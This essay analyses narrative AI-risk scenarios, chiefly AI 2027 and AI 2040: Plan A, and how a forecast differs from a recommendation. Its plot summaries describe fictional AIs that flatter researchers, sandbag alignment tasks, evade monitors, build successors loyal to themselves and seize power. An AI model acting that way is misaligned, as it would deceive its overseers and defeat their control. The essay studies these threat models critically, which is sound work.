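# Narrative scenarios and fiction as ways to communicate AI risk and policy

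## The scenarios in question and the ideas they assume

A narrative scenario is a dated, causally connected story of one possible future, written mainly to inform rather than entertain. Since 2025, some of the most widely read writing on AI risk has taken this form. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes almost month by month how an American company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. One committee vote then decides whether humanity dies out or a small group of executives and officials ends up controlling the world's most powerful machines.

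### Ideas behind the stories

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for better or worse. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution over the next decade. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. It means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, including writing software, running a company and negotiating a treaty.

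Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Alignment is hard because a modern system's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Engineers train a huge network of numbers, called weights, first to predict text, then to follow instructions and succeed at tasks. A developer can write down how the system ought to behave (in *AI 2027* this document is the "Spec") and train towards it, but cannot reliably look inside afterwards and tell a system that has adopted the rules from one that has only learned to appear to. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the second kind to a teenager who smiles and nods through a parent's lectures on politics, and whose views further lectures would barely change.

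An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *AI 2027* measures this acceleration with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. A higher multiplier means faster progress but does not change the limits on that progress. Suppose the cost of training a certain model halves every year when humans do the research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the AI researchers hit the diminishing returns that humans would have hit years later.

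A second limit is that better algorithms account for only about half of recent AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, or compute. The authors therefore calculate that algorithmic research at four times the normal speed only doubles the overall pace.

Sceptics object that finding a better algorithm takes experiments and experiments take compute, so a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for the same chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, grants that the objection points in the right direction, but thinks that faster-thinking researchers must get something more out of the same chips. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and most answered "somewhat faster". Small gains compound, and the team estimates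 that it would take roughly a year to get from the start of the explosion to superintelligence. The researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had been in, so their answers are fairly weak evidence for a speed-up that the plot depends on heavily.

### From a sketch to a calendar

In an early story of this kind, *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. The post describes two ways for things to go wrong. In one, machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, and society slowly loses control of the things it cannot measure. In the other, training produces systems that tend to extend their own influence, until they dominate and cause sudden breakdowns. The post contains no dates or invented companies.

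Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, called Christiano's "tales of doom" useful but wanted more detail. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year to 2026. Kokotajlo worked forwards because most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events are not arranged that way. Kokotajlo also expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story, and challenged critics to write an equally detailed one. The essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay and that the promised continuation past 2026 never came out. After publicly breaking with the company in 2024, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write it. The group published that sequel, *AI 2027*, on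 3 April 2025.

Later in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length argument against building superintelligence with methods like today's. Its middle part is a fictional story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and takes over. The story illustrates an argument that the book also makes directly, whereas *AI 2027* puts the story first and most of the argument in appendices and research supplements.

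The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026 and describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer. They impress in demonstrations and bungle things in practice. OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead, builds the largest data centres in the world and bets on AI that is good at AI research. Its competitors trail by three to nine months. Each system then helps to build the next:

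| System | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times | Misaligned, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Misaligned and working against its makers |
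| Agent-5 (race ending only) | November 2027 | No figure | Loyal to Agent-4 |

China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026 its leadership starts to centralize the country's AI research around DeepCent, another fictional company, which has excellent researchers but too few chips. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. The White House retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage and puts its own security people into OpenBrain. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

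Earlier systems reasoned in written English, which staff could read. Agent-3 reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers that carry far more information than words and that humans cannot follow. This change matters a great deal later in the scenario. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. By June most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. They wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. In July OpenBrain starts selling a cheaper version to the public, and companies nearly stop hiring programmers.

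By September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies are running at about fifty times human speed, so a year of work passes inside the company every week. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of it aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions the graders could not tell honest answers from those that only looked honest. The resulting system wants to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it regards the Spec much as some chief executives regard regulation. It does not try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor, which it intends to make loyal to Agent-4.

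Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. The evidence against Agent-4 is all circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. The story splits when the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

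In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Engineers apply quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives superb advice, and officials come to depend on it. It convinces the American military that China is using its AI to develop terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI convinces Beijing of the same about the United States, and both governments hand over land and money for robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace. Both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a system that the two misaligned AIs designed together and that secretly serves them. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities and kills nearly everyone.

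In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies one by one. The copies tell lies that contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned and speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but it reasons in English again, so staff can read what it is thinking. They study how its goals go wrong and find a training method that produces an aligned successor. To protect the American lead, the President shuts down five rival American projects and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain.

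In the hopeful branch of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and, unlike in the other branch, does what its owners want. China's own AI remains misaligned and secretly betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources of outer space. Peace follows, then cures for many diseases, an orchestrated and bloodless coup in China around 2030, and the settlement of the solar system. Control over the AIs is left with a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up that power or keep it permanently.

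Despite their different labels, the endings each include an arms race, a robot economy and a secret bargain between two AIs. The main technical difference is whether people can read the AIs' reasoning, which Alexander singles out as a pivotal choice.

### How the authors made it

The team used the 2021 method on a larger scale. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept writing what they thought would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again several times. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation to them, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style. Five supplements cover compute, timelines, the speed of the intelligence explosion, AI goals and security.

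They also ran tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems as a crisis unfolds. The front page of *AI 2027* lists about 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, while the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists more than 30 exercises and hundreds of reviewers. A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Most sessions end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a full world war.

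Every session starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has just stolen it. The exercises can therefore inform a guess about what people would do in that position, but they cannot show that anyone will ever be in it. The listed reviewers, who range from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI progress, looked at the text but did not necessarily agree with it.

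AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026 and is openly less certain after that, when AI begins to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo's team thinks progress from research assistant to superhuman at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario depicts. They compare writing the later chapters to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028, but the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year and, as Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying.

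### What kind of text is it?

On a podcast for the legal site *Lawfare* less than two weeks after *AI 2027* was published, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed a split between reviewers who admired the report's creativity and reviewers who doubted its method. Clara Collier, an editor who thinks highly of Kokotajlo's record, asked him in an interview why anyone should trust the report when parts of it read like science fiction (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Kokotajlo replied that a whole story is far less likely to come true than a single targeted claim, but that writing one out still shows which steps fit together.

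*AI 2027* is officially a prediction. Its front page says "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and two appendices warn that neither ending is a recommendation. I doubt many readers take it only as a prediction, and its authors don't quite do so either. They think the committee should vote to slow down, and they hope to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures. Alexander hopes that when real researchers consider letting AI systems think in neuralese, they will remember it as the decision that "doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing". He is giving a warning as well as a forecast, since he hopes readers will prevent what it predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026), which notes that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, describes it as a report "predicting dire outcomes" and treats Plan A as the prescription.

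A separate dispute is whether the story helps anyone make decisions. The AI Futures Project summarized the plot in eight takeaways, and some of them bear on real choices. One is that no American AI project is on track to protect its models from theft by a foreign state by 2027. But a reader can accept all eight and still not know which law to pass. In 2025 the group left that question for later work and pointed readers to an op-ed for some of its views on policy.

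## How a story, a scenario, a forecast and a recommendation differ

A reader can believe a prediction and still not know what to do about it, and advice can be sound even if its author expects everyone to ignore it. Much of the argument over *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* comes from readers who judge advice as if it were a prediction, or a prediction as if it were advice, and the works have sometimes made that easy to do. Readers can tell these kinds of text apart more easily by asking what the author asserts, what would show the assertion to be wrong, and what the author wants them to do.

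### Four kinds of text

An ordinary story makes no claim about what will happen. In the film *Terminator 2*, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war on 29 August 1997, and nobody thinks the film was wrong just because no war started that day. A story can carry a more general claim, for instance that armies shouldn't let computers launch nuclear weapons, but an invented plot isn't evidence for that claim. Readers only have to imagine the events. The story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story in this sense, even though the rest of the book contains many forecasts and demands. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, but not that it would do so in the particular way Sable does.

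A scenario makes a slightly stronger claim than a story. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, borrowed the word from Hollywood in the 1950s. He had no record of wars between nuclear powers to extrapolate from, so he invented sequences of events that could lead to one. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that a scenario should focus attention on causes and decision points, showing how a situation could come about step by step and what each actor could do along the way to prevent or advance it.

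On this account, the author claims only that the steps could follow from one another. A critic can show that they couldn't, for example because a factory in the plot makes more chips than its machines allow. The claim can still be true if history took another course.

The difference between a scenario and a forecast is clearest in a set of scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote five futures for advanced AI. They include a plateau in capabilities, corporations consolidating their power, geopolitical competition, and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. The team consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertainties and the ways each could turn out, then keeping the combinations that are consistent. A plateau and a rapid takeoff can't both happen, so nobody could read the whole set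 as a prediction. A minister would use the set by checking how a draft law would work in each of the five futures. The set is inadequate for this purpose if it leaves out a future that would have led the minister to change the law.

A forecast attaches a stated or implied probability, P(outcome), to something that may or may not happen. A single event rarely shows that a forecaster was wrong, because things with a 30 per cent chance do happen. But if a forecaster gives 30 per cent to a hundred different events and eighty of them occur, the forecaster's probabilities are too low. The reader has to judge how strongly to believe a forecast.

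A conditional forecast is P(outcome if policy), and people confuse it with the plain kind all the time. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a treaty has a 5 per cent chance of adoption, and that things go well with a probability of 70 per cent if governments adopt it and 30 per cent if they don't. Then:

P(things go well) = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.32

Anyone with these beliefs should expect a bad outcome but also think that the treaty more than doubles the chance of a good one. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, recalls first thinking that too many unlikely things had to go right. He noticed that he had taken this to mean the plan was unrealistic, when he could have concluded that the problem was very hard and this was the best plan available.

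Conditional forecasts are hard to check. If governments don't sign the treaty, nobody finds out what it would have done. Even if they do sign, its effect would be hard to isolate, because governments able to agree on such a treaty are probably more competent than usual and would do better with or without it. An adviser needs to know how much improvement the treaty itself would cause, which may be less than the total improvement seen after signing.

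A recommendation is a claim that a named actor should take a stated action. It needs conditional forecasts, but they aren't enough. In the standard theory of decisions, the value of an action is

value(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome if action) × value(outcome)

and the adviser recommends the action with the highest total. The forecaster supplies only the probabilities. Somebody still has to say how good or bad each outcome is, and has to do the same sum for the other options. An adviser can therefore get every probability right and still give bad advice, by overlooking a better option or by treating as a benefit something that the reader would hate.

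The reactions that Mowshowitz collected raise doubts about the state of the world that Plan A assumes, the effects it would have and the values behind it. More convincing characters or a smoother plot wouldn't resolve these doubts. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure about the state of the world. He would side with the plan's detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's position if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030. Soares questions the plan's effects, because he expects it would fail as written and thinks a complete shutdown has a better chance. Ramez Naam doubts the threat, but part of his complaint is about values. He grants that the plan is well-intentioned but objects that its monitoring rules violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments.

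A recommendation can be sound even if nobody follows it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defense of advice to a president, who can decide whether to sign the treaty. It works less well for ordinary readers, who can only decide whether to spend time campaigning for a treaty, because the chance of success matters a lot to that decision. Whether Plan A is feasible enough to justify campaigning for it is a separate dispute.

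### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In an August 2026 interview for Lawfare, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast" because each step was the team's best guess at what would come next. On the original website, he and his colleagues invite people to hold them to these guesses, which novelists don't usually do. They argue that concrete predictions, and public disagreement with those predictions, let everyone work out years later who was right, and they planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

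The description fits the race ending, which came out of that method, but it doesn't really fit the slowdown ending. The writers chose that branch for its hopefulness, so it can't also be their best guess about what comes next. It resembles a conditional forecast, since it starts from the committee voting the other way, but the result also had to be fairly good. Readers can't learn from it how often a vote to slow down would save humanity, because the writers picked an example in which it did.

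Mowshowitz compares the slowdown ending to a hail mary pass, a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game. He thinks the authors wrote a good outcome to show that one was possible in theory. If he is right, the slowdown ending is a scenario in Kahn's sense, attached to a forecast.

Critics have nonetheless read the pair of endings as advocacy, with some evidence. The website offers a green button for the slowdown ending and a red one for the race ending. The green ending also provides instructions of a sort, because it describes the White House concentrating computing power in one project and bringing in outside experts in enough detail that a real official could picture doing it. The supporting research is on secondary pages, for readers who are still interested after the story, which is how a good advocate would arrange it. On this reading, the disclaimer of any recommendation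 matters little, because the layout influences officials whether or not anybody meant it to.

The argument that the slowdown ending is a recommendation is strong for the committee's vote. Hardly anyone who finished both endings would want the committee to keep using Agent-4, and the authors agree. The argument is much weaker for the rest of that ending, in which the President guts five companies to benefit a sixth and a small committee ends up in charge of everything. In a 2026 retrospective on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project described its prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The second outcome is the slowdown ending, and the project would be unlikely to present it as a disaster if it were promoting it as a programme.

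*AI 2027* is mostly a forecast, with a scenario added as an alternative ending and an implied recommendation about one decision. This also explains how it could attract the opposite complaint, that it told nobody what to do. *AI 2027* makes it very clear that a company shouldn't hand its research to an AI it has caught deceiving it, but gives much less help to anyone who wants to avoid reaching that point.

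### What Plan A recommends and what it predicts

The AI Futures Project tried to be more careful with the sequel, Plan A. The team recommends that governments implement the plan but doesn't expect them to. It does predict that if they did, the effects would be those shown in the scenario. Plan A is therefore a recommendation that contains a long conditional forecast.

It also compares Plan A with four other courses for the United States. A recommendation needs this kind of comparison, but many policy papers skip it. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo arranged the plans by speed. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Plan C gives up a few months of the American lead for safety. Plan B does the same and also slows China down against its will, with anything from strict export controls to sabotage or missile strikes. Plan A is a verified deal with China to proceed slowly, and Plan S is to shut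 everything down.

The first difficulty is separating the policy from its effects. Signing a deal is clearly part of the policy, and China's response to the offer is clearly something to predict. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author this time, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably and try to thwart America when that would benefit them. But the scenario has America make only good choices from the present until 2040, rather than just one wise choice.

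That is a much bigger assumption, because the team is forecasting what follows if the United States makes the deal and then governs itself unusually well for more than a decade. A president deciding whether to sign would want to know what happens if the next two presidents are ordinary. The team does allow for imperfect implementation and consider some ways the deal could go wrong, including aggressive cheating by China. But a reader who takes the main story as a forecast of what the treaty alone would achieve will be too hopeful about it.

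Some details are neither advice nor prediction. The scenario assumes that, without a deal, AI companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030, which is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence sooner, and that the team likes to vary the default dates of its scenarios because it is uncertain and had already done 2027. He may also regret that almost nothing important happens in American regulation until the deal with China. That part of the plot matches neither his forecast nor his advice, because he thinks serious domestic rules are a more realistic first step and would make a deal more likely.

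Kokotajlo and Larsen differ on how much one part of the plan matters. Under the deal, companies would do their research and training in the open, which the team calls total research transparency. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense, the foundation of the deal". Larsen, answering a sceptical reader beneath *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), wrote that the plan did not depend on it and that laxer kinds of transparency would be consistent with the plan. Both statements may be defensible, since something can be central to the version the team likes best and still be replaceable. But a reader of the scenario sees one treaty with one set of terms and can't tell which terms the team would give up.

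People have put Plan A in almost all of these categories. Alexander calls it a wish list, a positive vision and a road map, though a wish list, unlike a road map, need not show how to reach the goal. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for" in its launch post, while its website's description for search engines is "a detailed forecast and recommendation". The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* treats the plan as an account of what people ought to do and criticises it on those terms. Charlie Bullock, one of the readers Mowshowitz quotes, likes the piece but insists that it is fiction.

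Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) described the group as advocating cooperation between America and China, and raised the possibility that its optimism might be a better sales pitch than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that the team would probably annoy people with clumsy framing. The team can still recommend a policy, just as a doctor can recommend an operation without being good at selling it. Readers should therefore judge Plan A as advice, by comparing it with the other options, rather than as a campaign leaflet.

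### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has made the most careful version of the complaint that Plan A mixes its categories. The AI Futures Project paid him as a part-time consultant for about a year, mostly to criticize drafts of the scenario, and acted on some of his points. It then asked him to write up his remaining criticisms for the launch and did not review the result. Ngo warns readers not to treat him as fully unbiased. If anything, the payment would give him a reason to soften his criticism, which is not especially gentle.

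Ngo sees Plan A as an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. He thinks the form has an advantage because it shows how the many details of a good future could fit together. The drawback is that readers can't tell why a given detail is included. The authors may want it, may not care either way, or may dislike it but have thought that leaving it out would be unrealistic.

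Ngo's main example is the event that gives the scenario its title. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and humanity passes the torch to them in 2040. Ngo asks whether this is the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or a good one chosen because others would readily accept it. He would want a far slower handover, because even if experts became confident that it was safe, most people couldn't understand the change and consent to it in two years. He adds that the authors may agree but think nothing more gradual or democratic is feasible. Readers can't tell from the scenario, because an optimistic forecaster rules out implausible and undesirable futures together, and the result doesn't show why this one was kept.

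Ngo finds the same problem in the pace of the 2030s. *Plan A* stresses how much progress the world would still enjoy during the slowdown ("five centuries in five years"). Ngo doubts that anyone wants this. He thinks even committed accelerationists would find it destabilising, and that many of them are accelerationists because they don't expect things to move that fast. He may be wrong that nobody wants it, since Alexander presents the speed as an attraction in *Introducing Plan A* and offers triple-digit growth to economists who would settle for double digits. But this rather supports the general point, because readers have to go to a separate blog post to learn that at least one contributor likes the pace as well as expecting it.

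Events can show that a forecast was too hopeful, and a better alternative can show that a recommendation was mistaken. Neither can show that someone writing an optimistic forecast assumed the wrong amount of good luck. Ngo calls the decision about how much to assume inherently political. He argues that the authors' choice led them to advocate faster progress and a quicker transfer of power than almost anyone else endorses, possibly without wanting either. They put a date in the title, although he had advised them to delete every date after the signing of the deal so that the later pace would visibly depend on how alignment research went and what citizens voted for.

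### The replies

Ngo guessed correctly about the handover. Mowshowitz would prefer a slower one and reports that the authors would too. Alexander explains that they didn't write it that way because the deal becomes more likely to collapse the longer it runs, as arms-control treaties tend to. A secret project using the small share of chips that inspectors never found would also have more time to succeed, and improving technology would eventually let people train dangerous systems on hardware too modest to track. The team therefore concluded that the world should get what it wants from the deal within a decade or two.

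The handover is also narrower than "passing the torch" suggests. In Alexander's account, the AIs take over a "sovereignty layer", such as the final say over launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders, elected and unelected, still make everyday policy. The intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards in the story "just for narrative flow". Alexander thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, humanity should let them wait.

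So 2040 contains at least two different kinds of event. The handover is a compromise between what the authors want and what they think the deal could survive. The explosion right after it is there to make the story easier to tell, and at least one contributor would advise against copying it. The text presents both with the same confidence, as consecutive events in one history, which makes it a very good example of Ngo's complaint.

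According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that shows which parts of the scenario are aspirational and which are realistic. The project gave a fuller answer to Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind. Krier had complained that such scenarios blend descriptive, predictive and normative statements into one story, and that the detail makes the result seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts part of this criticism. The team wishes it had separated the descriptive from the normative better, and says it wrote a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to do so, but it considers the difficulty inherent in the format. Borrowing Churchill's joke about democracy, the team calls scenarios the worst way to make recommendations about AI policy except for all the others. It argues that ordinary policy papers usually avoid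 making any real claims about the future.

Mowshowitz defends the format on similar grounds. A storyteller has to pick one path out of many and balance realism against hope. He sees no perfect way to do this, but thinks telling no stories would be far worse. He also rejects Ngo's advice about dates. He thinks that if a history had no dates, critics would mock that first, and they would be right. He dismisses the demand that authors make their work less catchy in case somebody misunderstands it, because he thinks people who stop at the headline would never have engaged with the rest.

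He has a point about dates, which readers need in order to judge whether one step leaves enough time for the next. His reply about labelling details is less convincing. An author can choose one path and still write in the margin, beside the handover, "we would have liked this to take longer". The AI Futures Project put that kind of information in a supplement, but Mowshowitz himself expects that most people who discuss Plan A won't read even the main text.

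Ngo feared that many of those people would hear only that the authors recommend giving AIs power by 2040. Mowshowitz predicted that they would first remember "we should slow down AI development", and then the deal with China. In the Axios summary he quotes, the group's prescription is to slow everything down. That fits Mowshowitz's prediction better than Ngo's fear, but it is only one summary.

For each detail in Plan A, readers can ask whether the authors would change it if they had a free hand, and whether they would bet on it if governments adopted the plan. The authors would delay the handover if they safely could, so it isn't a wish. They would presumably bet on very fast economic growth, which they defend at length in a supplement, so critics should challenge it as a forecast. The explosion of 2040 is neither a wish nor a forecast, so nobody needs to argue about it.

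### Advice without a plot

The team's claim that other writers avoid saying anything definite about the future is too sweeping. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has almost no plot. Aschenbrenner extrapolates from the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms since GPT-2 and argues that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then urges AI companies to protect their secrets far better and the United States to stay ahead of China. Readers can accept the trend lines and reject the advice, and the essay form makes it fairly easy to tell the two apart.

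Essays can also blur the line between a forecast and a recommendation. Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will be running some kind of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, and he also argues that no private company could be trusted to handle the technology. It is about as hard to tell whether he is predicting the project or recommending it as it is with anything in Plan A.

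An essayist can more easily skip the events between the present and the outcome than a scenario writer can. Thomas Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, lists *Situational Awareness* beside proposals from the White House, OpenAI and others, and observes that nobody has publicly worked through any of them as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. These proposals are abstract so that their advice fits many possible futures. As a result, Larsen argues, they don't explore the trade-offs in even one of those futures, and contradictions are more likely to stay hidden. He would like to see a large collection of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. That would also help with Ngo's problem. If a rival team wrote a plan in which the handover took fifty years, readers could see the disadvantages of the slower pace, and wouldn't have to guess whether 2040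 was a hope or a concession.

The works discussed so far fall into place roughly as follows:

| Work | Kind of text | What would show the authors wrong | What they ask of the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sable story | Fiction that illustrates an argument | A flaw in the argument, not in the plot | Imagine it, then judge the argument |
| The five futures of Özcan and colleagues | Scenario set | An impossible step, or a missing future that matters | Try plans against all five |
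| *AI 2027*, race ending | Forecast | Events that keep going differently | Believe it to some degree, or write a better one |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Scenario, with implied advice about one vote | A step that couldn't follow | See that the vote matters |
| *Situational Awareness* | Forecast and recommendation, without a plot | Broken trends, or a better policy | Support tighter security and an American lead |
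| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Recommendation containing a conditional forecast | Effects that wouldn't follow, or a better plan | Support the deal, or propose something better |

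## Why a detailed story seems more probable than it is

Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered the race ending of *AI 2027* as a forecast, so readers have to decide how strongly to believe it. The narrative form makes that unusually hard, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written.

### Multiplying steps and adding stories

For any two events A and B,

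P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A)

P(A and B) equals P(A) times the probability of B given A. The second factor can't be more than 1, so P(A and B) can't be more than P(A). For example, every future in which Chinese spies steal an American AI model and the White House retaliates is also a future in which the spies steal the model.

Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less probable. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is about 35 per cent. A reader could find every step likely even though the whole story probably won't happen.

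Critics who multiply the probabilities of a story's steps sometimes forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of a model has a 30 per cent chance, and that the White House has a 40 per cent chance overall of putting its own security people into the company, but a 90 per cent chance after a theft. The chance of both events is 0.30 × 0.90, or 27 per cent, but multiplying 0.30 by 0.40 gives only 12 per cent. Over ten steps, errors like this can make a moderately unlikely story look absurd.

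Critics also tend to miss what happens when several stories share an ending. Imagine eight stories, no two of which can both be true, each with a probability of 3 per cent. All eight end with humanity losing control of AI. Then

P(humanity loses control) ≥ 8 × 0.03 = 0.24

The total is at least 24 per cent because there may be routes that nobody wrote down. Each of the eight stories is 97 per cent likely to be false, but a critic who pointed this out about every one would not lower that total. In the race ending, humanity dies in 2030 after a theft, a 6–4 vote and a fake peace between two AIs. A version without the theft, or with the vote in 2031, would be a different story with the same outcome.

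So an improbable plot is not evidence for or against its ending, because someone still has to estimate how probable the other seven stories are. There are also many ways for AI to stall or for things to go well, and their probabilities add up in the same way.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

When people judge stories, they don't naturally apply the rule that a combination of events can't be more probable than any one of those events. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In their famous example, people read a description of a woman named Linda that fit a feminist much better than a bank teller. Most of them ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

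Another of their experiments is much closer to the case of *AI 2027*. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, more than three times as high.

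Tversky and Kahneman got the same pattern with other outcomes, and with 245 students as well as the forecasters:

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
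| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high guesses from dominating.)

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If the Soviet Union had already invaded Poland, a suspension of diplomatic relations would seem quite likely. That high probability, P(suspension if invasion), then raises the forecaster's estimate for both events together, although the forecaster should have multiplied it by the small chance of an invasion. A reader of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake. If a company lets a deceptive AI design its own successor, the successor may well be loyal to that AI, but the reader still has to multiply that probability by the chance that the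 company ever lets this happen.

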